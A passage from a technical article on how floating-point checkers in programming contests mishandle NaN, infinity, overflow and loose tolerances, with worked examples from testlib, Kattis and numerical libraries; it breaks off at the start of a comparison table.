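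The finiteness test has to come after the conversion to a 64-bit float. Python's `Decimal` type can hold 10⁹⁹⁹ as a finite number, so the value passes a finiteness test while it is still a `Decimal`. The `math` module then converts it to a float, where it becomes infinite. *PEP 485 (math.isclose) implementation* (Einat, 2015) showed that `math.isinf(Decimal("1e999"))` is true and that the square root of the same value is `inf`.

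C++ streams differ here too. Under the standard, a stream that reads 1e999 sets its error flag and stores the largest finite value. A checker that ignores the flag continues with that finite value, and the max(|*a*|, |*b*|) rule rejects it because the error is about a million times the limit.

### Special values the checker creates

Many checkers do arithmetic on the submitted values before they compare anything. Suppose a problem asks for two points 5 apart, and a submission prints "inf 0" for both. The checker tests each coordinate for NaN and finds none. It then subtracts one *x* coordinate from the other and gets NaN, because infinity minus infinity is NaN. The distance and its difference from 5 are then also NaN, so a test that rejects only when the difference exceeds the tolerance passes the output.

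Testing with `isfinite` instead stops this submission, but finite coordinates can cause the same trouble. Suppose the problem asks for an equilateral triangle, and the checker rejects if two sides differ in length by more than eps. A submission prints the corners (0, 0), (10²⁰⁰, 0) and (0, 10²⁰⁰), which form a right-angled triangle. The checker computes each side's length by squaring the differences between coordinates, adding the squares and taking the square root. The square of 10²⁰⁰ overflows, so all three lengths are infinite, every difference between them is NaN, and the triangle passes.

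In Python, squaring a difference this large with `dx * dx` gives infinity, but `dx ** 2` raises an exception and stops the checker. The `hypot` function, in both C and Python, finds the length without overflowing for corners of this size. Coordinates near the top of the floating-point range can still overflow when the checker subtracts them. A better defence is to limit the coordinates and state the limit in the problem. For example, rejecting unless −10⁹ ≤ *x* ≤ 10⁹ stops NaN, infinity, 1e999 and 10²⁰⁰.

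Small, ordinary numbers can also produce NaN. Suppose a problem asks for four points on one line, and the checker compares the slopes from the first point to each of the others. A submission prints (1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 5) and (7, 3). The slope from the first point to the second is 0/0, which is NaN. If the checker uses that slope as its reference and rejects the output only when a difference exceeds its tolerance, it accepts these points, although the three distinct ones form a triangle. Filtering the input for unusual numbers wouldn't catch this. The checker has to test that the points differ, or that the divisor isn't zero, before it divides.

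An accepting test stops all of these outputs at the final comparison, but it can also fail a correct output if the checker's own arithmetic produces a NaN. A checker that measures an angle with an inverse cosine can have the same bug as a contestant's program, where rounding pushes a ratio slightly above 1 and the inverse cosine returns NaN. Switching to a rejecting test would let the correct output pass, but it would also let in every other NaN. It is safer to keep the accepting test and reduce a ratio slightly above 1 to exactly 1 before taking the inverse cosine.

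### A checker that runs a calculator

This can happen even when a submission contains no real numbers. NWRRC's *Focusing on Costs* (2022), a problem from a regional contest for university teams in north-western Russia, describes a calculator with six buttons for sine, cosine, tangent and their inverses. The display starts at 0. Given two integers *a* and *b* from 1 to 10, the contestant must print a sequence of at most 1000 button presses that brings the display to *a*/*b*. The calculator breaks if an operation is inapplicable or produces infinity. According to the statement, the checker is written in C++, uses 64-bit floats and allows an absolute error of 10⁻⁹.

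An honest answer takes some ingenuity. The statement's sample answer for 2/1 uses eleven presses. Cosine turns the initial 0 into 1. Pressing inverse tangent and then sine turns 1/√*n* into 1/√(*n*+1), so four such pairs turn 1 into 1/√5. Inverse cosine followed by tangent then gives 2.

A shorter sequence would defeat a careless checker for every input. The submission prints 3, for the number of presses, and then "cos tan asin":

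1. The cosine of 0 is 1.
2. The tangent of 1 is about 1.557.
3. No real number has a sine of 1.557, so the inverse sine returns NaN.
4. The checker subtracts *a*/*b* and gets NaN.
5. If it only rejects errors greater than 10⁻⁹, it accepts.

The same three presses would pass for all 100 pairs of *a* and *b*. The output is an integer and three permitted words, so the checker itself must detect the undefined result. An accepting test at the end would be enough for this sequence, because all six functions return NaN for NaN input.

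A test at the end can miss an infinity, because later operations can turn it back into an ordinary number. For example, the inverse tangent of infinity is π/2. None of the calculator's six buttons produces infinity from a finite 64-bit float. Pressing "acos tan" from 0 takes the tangent of π/2, which is undefined in exact mathematics, but the stored π/2 is rounded, so the result is about 1.6·10¹⁶. If there were also a reciprocal button, pressing it twice would take the display from 0 to infinity and back to 0. The calculator should have broken at the first press, but the final display would not show this.

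The simplest protection is to call `isfinite` after every press. IEEE 754 also defines status flags. An operation that is invalid, divides by zero or overflows raises a flag, which stays raised until the program clears it. A C++ checker can clear the flags, run the whole sequence and then inspect them, which would catch the double reciprocal. With either method, the checker would still reject a sequence that is valid only in exact arithmetic. If a step that should give exactly 1 gives slightly more, the next inverse sine is undefined and the calculator breaks.

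## What absolute, relative and loose tolerances let through

When a wrong answer is finite, its error is an ordinary number, so code that accepts small errors and code that rejects large ones give the same verdict. That verdict depends only on how large an error the rule allows, and rules with the same eps can allow errors of very different sizes.

Instead of the usual "absolute or relative" rule, a setter can require both errors to be within eps ("absolute and relative") or add the two tolerances together, as NumPy's `isclose` does. With the same eps for both parts, the largest error each rule allows is

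absolute or relative: eps · max(1, |*b*|)

absolute and relative: eps · min(1, |*b*|)

sum: eps + eps · |*b*|

where *b* is again the expected answer. With eps at 10⁻⁶, the rules accept these values:

| Expected answer | Absolute or relative | Absolute and relative | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ | only 0 | −10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁸ | −0.99·10⁻⁶ to 1.01·10⁻⁶ | 0.999999·10⁻⁸ to 1.000001·10⁻⁸ | as "or", plus 10⁻¹⁴ at each end |
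| 1 | 0.999999 to 1.000001 | 0.999999 to 1.000001 | 0.999998 to 1.000002 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁹ ± 1000 | 10⁹ ± 0.000001 | 10⁹ ± 1000.000001 |

The sum rule is widest compared with "absolute or relative" when the expected answer is 1. Its absolute and relative parts are then equal, so it is twice as wide. For expected answers of 0.1 and 10 it is 1.1 times as wide, and at 10⁹ the difference is negligible. Few wrong programs come close enough to the limit for the choice between these two rules to matter.

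"Absolute and relative" is far stricter for very small and very large answers. For an expected answer of 10⁻⁸, its limit is a hundred million times smaller than that of the other two. For 10⁹, its limit is about eight times the gap between neighbouring 64-bit floats, so a correct program that sums a long list of numbers may fail.

Contest rules don't always make clear which one applies. Virginia Tech (2018), in the rules of its high school contest, mentions "an absolute and/or relative error bound" and leaves the details to each problem. The University of Virginia's *2025 contest* (2025) gives a formula instead. If the correct answer is *y*, it accepts *x* if

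min(|*x* − *y*|, |*x* − *y*| / *y*) ≤ 10⁻⁶

This is clear, and it works for that problem because the answers are probabilities, which can't be negative. But the formula divides by *y* rather than |*y*|, so a checker that used it for negative answers would accept any finite number. If the expected answer is −5 and a submission prints 42, the quotient is 47 / (−5), or −9.4, which is less than 10⁻⁶.

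### Answers smaller than the tolerance

Suppose a problem asks for the probability that *n* fair coin tosses all come up heads, with *n* from 1 to 1000 and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The answer is 2⁻ⁿ, which drops below 10⁻⁶ at *n* = 20, so a program that always prints 0 passes for 981 of the 1000 possible inputs. Changing the rule to "absolute or relative" doesn't help, because any output within the absolute tolerance still passes. The checker would even accept −0.0000005 for *n* ≥ 21, although a probability can't be negative.

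The University of Virginia's problem has the same weakness. It asks for one probability per city, for up to 100,000 cities, and in the sample outputs the probabilities sum to 1. If the cities form a chain, as in the first sample, and each city keeps half of what reaches it, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A program can compute the first 19 correctly, print 0 for the other 99,981 and pass. The outputs of a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities, also shrink as the list grows.

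A purely relative tolerance rejects the constant 0, because its relative error is 1 for every nonzero answer. In the coin problem this would work for every *n*, since 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁻³⁰¹ and fits in a 64-bit float. The setter could also ask for the base-10 logarithm of the probability, which is about −301.03 for *n* = 1000. An absolute-or-relative tolerance then allows an error of 0.0003 in the logarithm, or about 0.07% in the probability.

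Standard treatments advise against relative error when the correct answer can be 0. *Comparing floating point values*, from the manual of the C++ testing framework crpcut, recommends absolute differences near zero and relative differences for large numbers. A comparison module on Hackage, the Haskell package archive, follows an algorithm from Donald Knuth's *Seminumerical Algorithms* and warns against using it to test whether a value is roughly zero. Knuth's method multiplies eps by a power of two taken from the larger number's exponent, so the allowed error stays constant between one power of two and the next, then doubles.

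A relative eps of 1, which a setter might type by accident when they mean 1%, lets the constant 0 pass everywhere. If the rule divides by the larger of the two values, any positive number also passes for any positive answer, because two positive numbers always differ by less than the larger one. GDSC Test's *Relative Equality*, the documentation of a Java testing library, points out that this version of relative error can't exceed 2, the value it takes for 1 and −1. Code can therefore check that the tolerance is between 0 and 2, but that check would accept the mistyped 1.

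### Whole numbers

If the expected answer is a count of exactly 1,000,000 and the relative tolerance is 10⁻⁵, the checker allows an error of 10. It therefore accepts 20 wrong whole numbers, including 1,000,005. For any expected count of 100,000 or more, the checker can't detect an off-by-one error.

Some bugs cause a relative error that shrinks as the input grows, so a relative tolerance accepts them on large inputs. The number of pairs among *n* people is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A program that forgets to subtract 1 prints *n*²/2, which has a relative error of 1/(*n* − 1). If eps is 10⁻⁵, the program passes when *n* is at least 100,001. Setters like large inputs because they expose slow programs, but a test with three people is better for catching this bug, since the program prints 4.5 instead of 3.

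Even an eps of 0 can be too loose for very large counts. Above 2⁵³, about 9·10¹⁵, a 64-bit float can't hold every whole number. The parser turns 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992, so a checker that compares floats treats them as equal. It should compare counts as integers or as text.

In optimisation problems, a tolerance can also pass a program that finds the wrong solution. If the cheapest route costs 10⁹ and the relative tolerance is 10⁻⁶, a route that costs 1000 more also passes. Horváth and Verhoeff (2003), in *Numerical Difficulties in Pre-University Informatics Education and Competitions*, give a much closer pair: two paths between points with small integer coordinates, with lengths √990 + √86 and √778 + √165. Both lengths are about 40.737883940, and they differ by roughly 2·10⁻¹¹. If a program picks the longer path, any ordinary tolerance will still accept the length it prints.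 Whether that is a false accept is debatable, because the length is right to ten decimal places. If the problem asked which path is shorter, the same program would be wrong.

A relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ permits a large absolute error when the answer is large. maroonrk, writing on the contest site Codeforces, described a submission that printed 331997342.4970105 when the expected answer was 331997010.5. The output was off by almost 332, but its relative error was exactly 10⁻⁶, so it should have passed under the contest's rule. The checker rejected it. The comparison code had added 10⁻¹⁵ to its limits to allow for rounding, but neighbouring floats of this size are about 6·10⁻⁸ apart, so the addition changed nothing.

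### A checker that allows an error of 0.1

The University of Waterloo in Canada holds a local programming contest every term. According to the university's *Waterloo Programming Contests*, the fall contests help to select its teams for the ICPC, the main international contest for universities. One of the university's checkers, `Bcheck.cpp`, has a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and an absolute tolerance of 0.1. For each expected answer, it reads a submitted value and accepts it if either its relative or its absolute error is within the corresponding limit.

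The comparisons come from Mirzayanov's *testlib.h*, a C++ library for writing checkers. Its functions add 10⁻¹⁵ to the tolerance and reject NaN and infinity when the expected answer is finite, so any wrong answers they accept here are finite too.

Above 100,000 the relative margin is the larger one and the 0.1 has no effect. Below that, the 0.1 sets the limit:

| Expected answer | Accepted values |
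|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 100 | 99.9 to 100.1 |
| 100,000 | 99,999.9 to 100,000.1 |
| 10⁷ | 9,999,990 to 10,000,010 |

Whether the 0.1 is harmless depends on the range of the answers, which the code doesn't show. It does no damage if every answer is above 100,000, or if the answers are whole numbers, since no wrong whole number lies within 0.1 of the right one. It ruins the problem if the answers are probabilities, because a program that always prints 0.5 passes whenever the true answer is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the answers are lengths of a few hundred, it accepts errors of about one part in several thousand, which might let through a crude approximation.

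The checker's description of itself is unhelpful because it prints both tolerances to five decimals, as "max absolute error 0.10000 or relative error = 0.00000". A setter who read only the second figure would think the checker was extremely strict.

### How often a guess passes

With an absolute tolerance of eps and answers in a range of width *R*, a random guess passes one test with a probability of about 2 · eps / *R*. For a range from 0 to 1 and an eps of 10⁻⁶, this is two in a million. If the program makes a fresh guess each time, its chance of passing *k* tests is about (2 · eps / *R*)ᵏ.

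The table assumes that the setter draws each test at random, with every possible answer equally likely (in the coin problem, every *n*).

| Program | One test | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess from 0 to 1, eps 10⁻⁶ | 0.000002 | 10⁻⁵⁷ |
| Random guess from 0 to 1, eps 0.1 | 0.19 | 6·10⁻⁸ |
| Random whole number from 1 to 10, eps 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Always 0 in the coin problem, eps 10⁻⁶ | 0.981 | 0.83 |

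Random guessing has almost no chance of passing ten tests, even with an eps of 0.1. With a single test, the chance depends on the number of attempts. If each guess has a two-in-a-million chance of passing, half a million guesses have a 63% chance of at least one success. Adding a second test with the same odds cuts that 63% to about two in a million, a far larger reduction than making eps ten times smaller would give.

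The last row doesn't improve in the same way, because most of the answers are close to 0. A program that always prints 0 still has a five in six chance of passing ten random tests. A single test with *n* = 3, where the answer is 0.125, is enough to reject it. The setter can find such gaps by submitting a few programs that print only 0, 1 or the sample answer and checking how many tests each one passes.

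### Correct answers printed with too few digits

fonmagnus, a Codeforces user, had a correct method for a problem about choosing a meeting point on a line, but the checker rejected the output. It reported an expected answer of 40759558, a submitted value of 40759600, and an error of 0.0000010. The real difference is 42, and the tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allowed about 40.8. The relative error was 1.03·10⁻⁶, which the message rounded until it looked equal to the limit.

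The calculation was correct, but C++ streams print six significant digits by default, so the program wrote 4.07596e+07 and lost the last two digits. The same solution passed once fonmagnus set the output precision. A commenter added that `fixed` alone, which prints six digits after the decimal point, would also have worked.

The default format doesn't always cause a rejection. Rounding an eight-digit number to six digits changes it by at most 50, while the tolerance allows an error of 10 for an answer of ten million and 50 for an answer of fifty million. Near 40.8 million, about four in five answers would still have been accepted after rounding. A program with this fault can therefore pass for a while before it fails, and here the checker reported an error at the 36th number. The contestant may then look for the mistake in the wrong place. Another Codeforces user got the same message for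 three versions of a binary search and could not see what was wrong with any of them.

Printing fewer digits can also hide a numerical error. A comment on Codeforces discussed a binary search that stopped with an error of 10⁻⁹, which a later multiplication by 100,000 could turn into 10⁻⁴. The program might have produced 2.0001 instead of 2. But the answers to that problem were always multiples of 0.5, so printing two decimals rounded the error away.

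An eps of 10⁻⁵ would have accepted fonmagnus's answer, since rounding to six significant digits gives a relative error of at most 5·10⁻⁶. It would also have accepted meeting points more than 400 units from the right one. Virginia Tech's rules instead make contestants responsible for printing enough digits.

### Choosing eps

A good tolerance is larger than the error of any reasonable correct program and smaller than the error of the wrong programs the setter wants to catch. Before choosing one, the setter has to know how accurate the stored answers are.

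Horváth and Verhoeff, who both helped run the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, explain how an inexact reference solution leads to wrong verdicts. Let *x* be the exact answer, *y* the slightly larger value that the reference solution computed, and δ the tolerance. The checker measures errors from *y*, so it rejects *x* − δ, which is within δ of *x*, and accepts *y* + δ, which isn't. Widening the tolerance by the largest possible error in *y* would end the false rejects but allow even more false accepts. Horváth and Verhoeff conclude that the reference solution must be much more accurate than the problem demands.

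If eps is 10⁻⁶ and the stored answer is off by 10⁻⁷, the checker may pass an error of 1.1·10⁻⁶ or fail one of 0.95·10⁻⁶, which is probably tolerable. If the stored answer is off by 10⁻⁵, every accurate submission fails. A student posting on a page at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, suspected that contestants solving a problem called Aspen Avenue might have to copy the judge's method of calculation, including its errors. This was a single complaint, with no evidence that the stored answers were wrong. Setters can check their stored answers by rerunning the reference solution at a higher precision and comparing the results.

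The accuracy contestants can achieve depends on the problem's conditioning, which is how strongly a small change in the input affects the answer. The equation *x*² − 2*x* + 1 = 0 has the double root 1. Lowering the last coefficient by 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error, moves the roots to 1 ± 10⁻⁸. Correct programs that round differently can disagree by that much, so some of them would fail with an eps of 10⁻⁹. Horváth and Verhoeff advise setters to exclude such inputs.

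An answer can be inaccurate because of the method used rather than the problem itself. One example is 10⁻⁸*x*² + *x* − 1 = 0, whose positive root is very close to 1. In 32-bit floats, the textbook formula gives 0 because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, while a rearranged formula gives the right answer. In 64-bit floats, the textbook formula is off by less than 10⁻⁸, so an eps of 10⁻⁶ accepts the answers from both formulas. That is fine unless the problem is meant to test numerical skill, in which case the setter needs a smaller eps or harder inputs.

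Relative tolerances can also fail after subtraction. The Boost C++ Libraries' page on floating-point comparison gives the example of sin(*x*) − sin(4*x*). Near some of this function's zeros, two sines of ordinary size nearly cancel, leaving mostly rounding error, so the relative error can be arbitrarily large. Only an absolute tolerance makes sense there. Boost suggests starting with machine epsilon (the gap between 1 and the next float, about 2.2·10⁻¹⁶) times the largest of the values involved, then adjusting by trial and error.

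By this estimate, a problem that subtracts numbers of about 10⁹ needs an absolute tolerance of at least 2·10⁻⁷, and the usual 10⁻⁶ is only five times that. With numbers of about 10¹², it needs at least 2·10⁻⁴. A checker that accepts an absolute or relative error of 10⁻⁶ is then too strict for small answers, because its tolerance doesn't grow with the input numbers. Smaller problems can use a tighter tolerance. Topcoder's *CandyMaking*, which adds up weight differences for at most 50 classmates, allows an absolute or relative error of at most 10⁻⁹.

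Once the setter knows how accurate correct programs can be, they can find the upper limit for eps by running wrong ones, such as programs that always print 0, miscount by one or take a greedy shortcut. If a wrong program's largest error over all the tests is 10⁻³ and the worst correct program is off by 10⁻⁸, an eps of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵ separates them comfortably. If the wrong program's largest error is no larger than the worst correct program's, no eps can separate them, and the setter has to change the tests or the question.

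### When to ask for exact output

Setters can often remove the need for a tolerance by changing the question, without making the problem easier. The answers to fonmagnus's problem were always multiples of 0.5, because the best meeting point is the average of two integers. The setters could have asked for twice the coordinate and compared whole numbers, which would also have avoided disputes about digits.

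Horváth and Verhoeff also suggest asking for an integer in *Triangles*, a task from the 2002 Baltic Olympiad in Informatics that asks for the total area covered by a set of triangles. The area is always a multiple of one half, so the task could have asked for twice the area. That would have avoided a precision problem as well, because the total can reach 998,001,000 and a 32-bit float doesn't have enough binary digits to store areas of that size to the nearest half. Horváth and Verhoeff recommend avoiding floating-point numbers in school contests wherever possible.

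Many contests also make probabilities exact by asking for the fraction *P*/*Q* modulo a large prime such as 998244353. The answer is the whole number below the prime that, when multiplied by *Q*, leaves the same remainder as *P* on division by the prime. Modulo 7, for example, 1/2 is 4, because 2 · 4 = 8, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. In this form, very small probabilities no longer look like 0, and an answer that is only close is wrong.

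Comparing answers as text, rounded to a fixed number of decimal places, is not a safe substitute for a tolerance. If the exact answer is 0.125, one correct program may compute 0.12499999999999999 and print 0.12, while another prints 0.13. The University of Waterloo's *Waterloo ACM Programming Contest* (2003) told contestants to round in the standard way, with 0.5 becoming 1, and said that the calculations would be stable. But the GNU C library's `printf` rounds 0.5 to 0 when printing no decimals, so contestants who relied on it could break the rule without knowing.

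Rounding errors can affect a problem with integer output if its conditions involve decimals. xiaowuc1, another Codeforces user, questioned the stored answers to a problem called *Rationalization*, which asks for a fraction *A*/*B* between *C* − *F* and *C* + *F* with the smallest possible *A*, and then the smallest *B*. A checker can compare the two integers exactly. But if a fraction lies at the edge of the range, rounding may put it inside for one program and outside for another, and the two programs then print completely different integers.

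## What published comparison code does

Contest setters seldom write their own floating-point comparison. On Codeforces and in many other contests, they call testlib, the C++ library behind the University of Waterloo's checker, so how testlib handles NaN and infinity affects every checker that uses it.

Mirzayanov explained on Codeforces that the library is a single header file that setters put in the same directory as their checker. Later fixes don't reach a copy until someone replaces it, and people can also edit their copies. The copy on Waterloo's server is version 0.9.40-SNAPSHOT and includes two functions, `doubleCompareRel` and `doubleCompareAbs`, that the university may have added. Mirzayanov's *Releases* page lists no change to number parsing or comparison in version 0.9.41, so that version probably treats numbers the same way.

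### How testlib reads a number

C's own parser accepts more than a contest needs. Besides "nan" and "inf", it reads hexadecimal numerals, as Microchip's *6.19.31 strtod Function* describes, so 0x1p1 is another way to write 2. The C99 standard, in *7.20.1.3 The strtod, strtof, and strtold functions*, also allows further forms when a program runs under another country's settings. testlib therefore examines each token before converting it. In Mirzayanov's code, a function called `stringToDouble` goes through these steps:

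1. It refuses the token if any character is not a digit, a point, a plus or minus sign, or the letter e (small or capital).
2. It refuses the token if it has no digits, more than one point, more than one e, or more than two of either sign.
3. It asks C's `sscanf` to convert the token, and refuses it if any characters are left over.
4. It refuses the result if it is NaN.
5. It returns the result.

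Step 1 rejects "nan", "inf" and hexadecimal numerals. Step 3 is still necessary because a token such as "2-3" contains only permitted characters. `sscanf` would convert the 2 and leave "-3" unread.

Step 4 looks redundant, since no token that passes step 1 can spell NaN. But the library's changelog includes the entry "Fixed bug with nan in stringToDouble", without describing the bug. The fix is probably old, because the changelog lists the newest changes first and this entry comes just below one about compatibility with versions before 0.8.7. A checker with an even older copy of the library may lack the fix.

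None of the five steps tests for infinity. The token 1e999 has four digits and one e, so it passes steps 1 and 2. `sscanf` turns it into infinity, which isn't NaN, and the function returns it. A 1 followed by 400 zeros gets through in the same way.

testlib also has a strict reader, meant mainly for checking the setters' own input files. It refuses the letter e, a plus sign, unnecessary leading zeros and any token longer than 1000 characters. After the conversion it refuses NaN and anything beyond ±10³⁰⁰. The 1 with 400 zeros is short enough to reach the conversion, but fails the size test. A setter could use the strict reader on submissions, but it would also refuse 1e-07, which is how a C++ stream prints 0.0000001 by default.

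A better way to stop infinity is to give `readDouble` a range. The call `ouf.readDouble(-1e9, 1e9)` reads a number from the submission's output and rejects it if it is below -1e9 or above 1e9. Infinity is above the upper limit, so the call rejects it. The range check alone would let NaN through, but the parser has already rejected NaN by then.

Testlib reads the answer file with the same parser it uses for submissions. A submission that prints "nan" gets "wrong output format", but "nan" in the answer file produces "FAIL", which marks an error on the setters' side. A reference solution that writes "nan" therefore can't make the checker accept everything. However, if the answer file contains 1e999, the checker continues with an infinite expected answer.

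### How testlib compares two numbers

The main comparison function, `doubleCompare`, takes the expected answer, the submitted value and eps. It deals with special values before doing any arithmetic:

1. If the expected answer is NaN, it accepts only NaN.
2. If the expected answer is infinite, it accepts only an infinity with the same sign.
3. If the expected answer is finite and the submitted value isn't, it rejects.
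4. If the absolute error is at most eps, it accepts.
5. Otherwise it multiplies the expected answer by 1 − eps and by 1 + eps, and accepts only if the submitted value lies between the two products.

Steps 4 and 5 accept a value only when a comparison is true, so a NaN would fail both even without step 3. An infinite submitted value can't widen its own tolerance because the function rejects it before calculating one. If a setter swaps the first two arguments, the function treats the submitted infinity as the expected answer, finds that the other value is finite, and still rejects at step 2.

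Step 1 never applies to numbers read directly by `readDouble`, but it matters when a checker calculates values from both outputs. If the checker computes one slope from the jury's points and another from the contestant's, and both calculations divide 0 by 0, `doubleCompare` accepts the pair.

The function also adds 10⁻¹⁵ to eps before comparing. This corrects the fault that maroonrk reported, because the extra allowance now grows with the expected answer. For maroonrk's answer of 332 million, it is about 3·10⁻⁷, five or six times the gap between neighbouring floats. With an eps of 10⁻⁶, the extra allowance is only a billionth of the tolerance.

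### Numbers above 10³⁰⁰

In testlib, a number counts as infinite if it is above 10³⁰⁰ or below −10³⁰⁰, although 64-bit floats go up to about 1.8·10³⁰⁸. Step 2 therefore treats all numbers above 10³⁰⁰ as equal. If the expected answer is 10³⁰⁵, a submission passes if it prints 1e999 or 9·10³⁰⁷, which is 900 times too large.

Few contest problems have answers this large, but one could ask for *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*) with a relative error of at most 10⁻⁹. The answer exceeds 10³⁰⁰ from *n* = 167 and fits in a 64-bit float up to *n* = 170. For *n* from 167 to 170, a program can pass by printing 1e999. For larger *n*, the checker reads the expected answer as infinity too.

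BluoCaroot (2024), in *problem with testlib.h readDouble*, seems to have run into this rule while preparing a problem. The ready-made checker `rcmp9` accepted outputs that didn't fit in a 64-bit float even when their relative error was above 10⁻⁹. The code would do this if the expected answers were also too large, because it would then treat both values as infinite. BluoCaroot got the same result after reading the numbers as text, converting them to a wider floating-point type and adapting the comparison functions. The wider type would have made no difference if the adapted functions kept the limit of 10³⁰⁰. Asking for the logarithm of the answer avoids the issue.

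### An unguarded function in the same library

testlib's `doubleDelta` returns a number instead of a verdict: the absolute error or the relative error, whichever is smaller. (If the expected answer is within 10⁻⁹ of zero, it returns the absolute error.) Checkers often use it to print the error in their message. This is probably why the message that fonmagnus received gave an error of 0.0000010 for two numbers that differed by 42.

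In Mirzayanov's testlib, `doubleDelta` does not test for NaN or infinity. A checker that rejects when `doubleDelta(j, p) > EPS` therefore gives nearly the same verdicts as `doubleCompare` on ordinary numbers, but it can accept a wrong answer when the expected value is infinite. Suppose the expected answer is infinite and the submission prints 42. The absolute error is infinity, and the relative error is infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. testlib's minimum function returns its second argument when either one is NaN, so `doubleDelta` returns NaN. The comparison `NaN > EPS` is false, so the checker accepts 42.

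The table compares the two functions with an eps of 10⁻⁶. Values of NaN can reach them only from the checker's own calculations.

| Expected | Submitted | `doubleCompare` | `doubleDelta` returns | Reject if `doubleDelta` > eps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | NaN | fail | NaN | pass |
| 2 | infinity | fail | infinity | fail |
| NaN | 42 | fail | NaN | pass |
| infinity | 42 | fail | NaN | pass |
| infinity | infinity | pass | NaN | pass |
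| 10³⁰⁵ | 9·10³⁰⁷ | pass | 899 | fail |

The last row is the only one where `doubleDelta` gives the better verdict, because it has no limit at 10³⁰⁰.

Scores are less well protected than verdicts. The code that writes a testlib checker's points to an XML result file stops with an error if the score is positive infinity. A NaN score passes this check because it isn't equal to infinity, so the code writes "nan" into the file. The effect depends on the judging system that reads it.

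These functions will probably change rarely, because Mirzayanov strongly discourages altering the library's behaviour and has added automated tests to catch accidental changes. Some test individual functions, and others run two complete checkers, `fcmp` and `wcmp`, which compare lines and words rather than numbers.

### The Kattis package format

Kattis, an online judge that began at KTH in Stockholm, publishes a specification for packaging contest problems. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023) defines exactly how a floating-point number may look. Written as a regular expression (a compact pattern for matching text), the definition is:

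```
[+-]?([0-9]*\.[0-9]+|[0-9]+\.?)([Ee][+-]?[0-9]+)?
```

The number may start with a sign. It must contain at least one digit, with or without a decimal point, and may end with an exponent. The pattern matches 17, 17., .5, +5 and 0.17e2, but not "nan", "inf", 0x1p1 or 1,5.

The specification's definition of a number matches 1e999. The specification allows a judging system to limit the number of digits, provided it supports at least 30 before and 30 after the decimal point. Such a limit could exclude a 1 followed by 400 zeros, but not 1e999, which has only four digits. The definition sets no limit on the exponent, so any program that follows it still needs to check after conversion that the value is finite.

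The rule covers numbers read by the contest system's own tools or the default validator (Kattis's word for a checker), whether they are in submissions or in the package's files, including the expected answers. A custom validator does its own parsing and may accept whatever its language's library accepts.

To test such a validator, Kattis provides an optional folder, `data/invalid_output`, for test cases with outputs that the validator must reject. A setter can put "nan", 1e999 and an empty file there, and the package fails its checks if the validator accepts any of them. The package also has a folder for correct and incorrect solutions, but incorrect solutions usually print ordinary wrong numbers, so they test NaN only if the setter thinks to write one that prints it.

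A problem that needs no special judging can use the default validator, whose settings include an absolute tolerance and a relative tolerance. If the problem setter gives no tolerance, the validator compares numbers as text, so 2.0 fails against 2. Otherwise, its source code rejects a number unless the error is at most the absolute tolerance or at most the relative tolerance scaled by the expected answer. A NaN or an infinity therefore fails against any finite expected answer. DOMjudge, a judging system that many ICPC regional contests run, has a default validator with the same settings and the same form of comparison.

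### How other libraries treat special values

Python's `math.isclose` and NumPy's `isclose` don't treat NaN as close to any value, even another NaN, and they treat infinity as close only to an infinity with the same sign. NumPy's `equal_nan` option makes two NaNs match. It is off by default in `isclose` and `allclose`, but on by default in `numpy.testing.assert_allclose`, which programmers use in automated tests. If the answer file contains NaN where a number should be, a program with the same bug fails a checker that uses `allclose` but passes one that uses `assert_allclose`.

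Like `doubleDelta`, the `relative_difference` function in the Boost C++ libraries returns a number, but it replaces undefined results. It returns the largest finite float if either value is NaN or only one is infinite, and 0 if both are infinities of the same sign. Since the result is never NaN, a checker can safely use either a rejecting or an accepting test on it.

JUnit, a Java framework, accepts two values if Java's `compare` method treats them as equal or if they differ by at most the tolerance. Two NaNs therefore match, and so do two equal infinities. `EXPECT_DOUBLE_EQ`, a check in the C++ framework GoogleTest, accepts numbers up to four representable floats apart. It never accepts NaN, but it treats infinity as the next float after the largest finite one, so the four largest finite floats match infinity.

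O'Sullivan's (2011) Haskell numerical library uses the strictest rule. Its relative error is NaN if either value is infinite, and its equality test returns false whenever the relative error is NaN, so even two equal infinities don't match. In R, comparing a number with NaN gives NA, a missing value. Using NA as an `if` condition raises an error, so a checker written in R that doesn't handle NA would crash instead of accepting the answer.

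Software outside contests also contains the faulty patterns. Cantera, a set of programs for calculating chemical reactions, had a function in version 2.1.2 that returned 1 if two numbers were "not within tolerance" and 0 otherwise. It returned 1 only if the difference was greater than a limit, which included a multiple of the average size of the two numbers. If either number was NaN, the comparison was false, and if either was infinite, the limit was infinite too. The function therefore treated both NaN and infinity as within tolerance of 2. The limit also included an allowance for steep curves, calculated from two slopes. If either slope was NaN, the limit was NaN and any two numbers matched.

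The comparison function in COMPAS, a program that simulates pairs of stars, uses an accepting test but scales the tolerance by the larger value. In the code given in COMPAS's *Floating-point comparisons*, the function returns 0 if the numbers are equal, −1 if the first is smaller and 1 if it is larger. It returns 0 for infinity and 2, treating them as equal. When it compares infinity with itself, the difference is NaN, so the equality test fails, and the function returns 1 because infinity isn't less than itself. It also returns 1 for NaN and 2 in either order, so it treats whichever comes first as larger. COMPAS has a setting for exact comparison, which corrects the results for infinity but not for NaN.

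A comparison can check for finiteness and still accept wrong answers. libcerf, a library for mathematical functions called error functions, tests its results with a function in *testtool.h* that first checks whether each value is finite. If neither value is finite, the relative error is 0, so NaN matches infinity and positive infinity matches negative infinity. The tests would miss a bug that returned NaN where the correct result was infinite. In a contest, this rule would do no harm as long as every expected answer was finite.

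The table shows which pairs each routine treats as equal. The first value is the expected answer, and the tolerances are small and positive.

| Routine | 2 and NaN | 2 and infinity | NaN and NaN | infinity and infinity | infinity and 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
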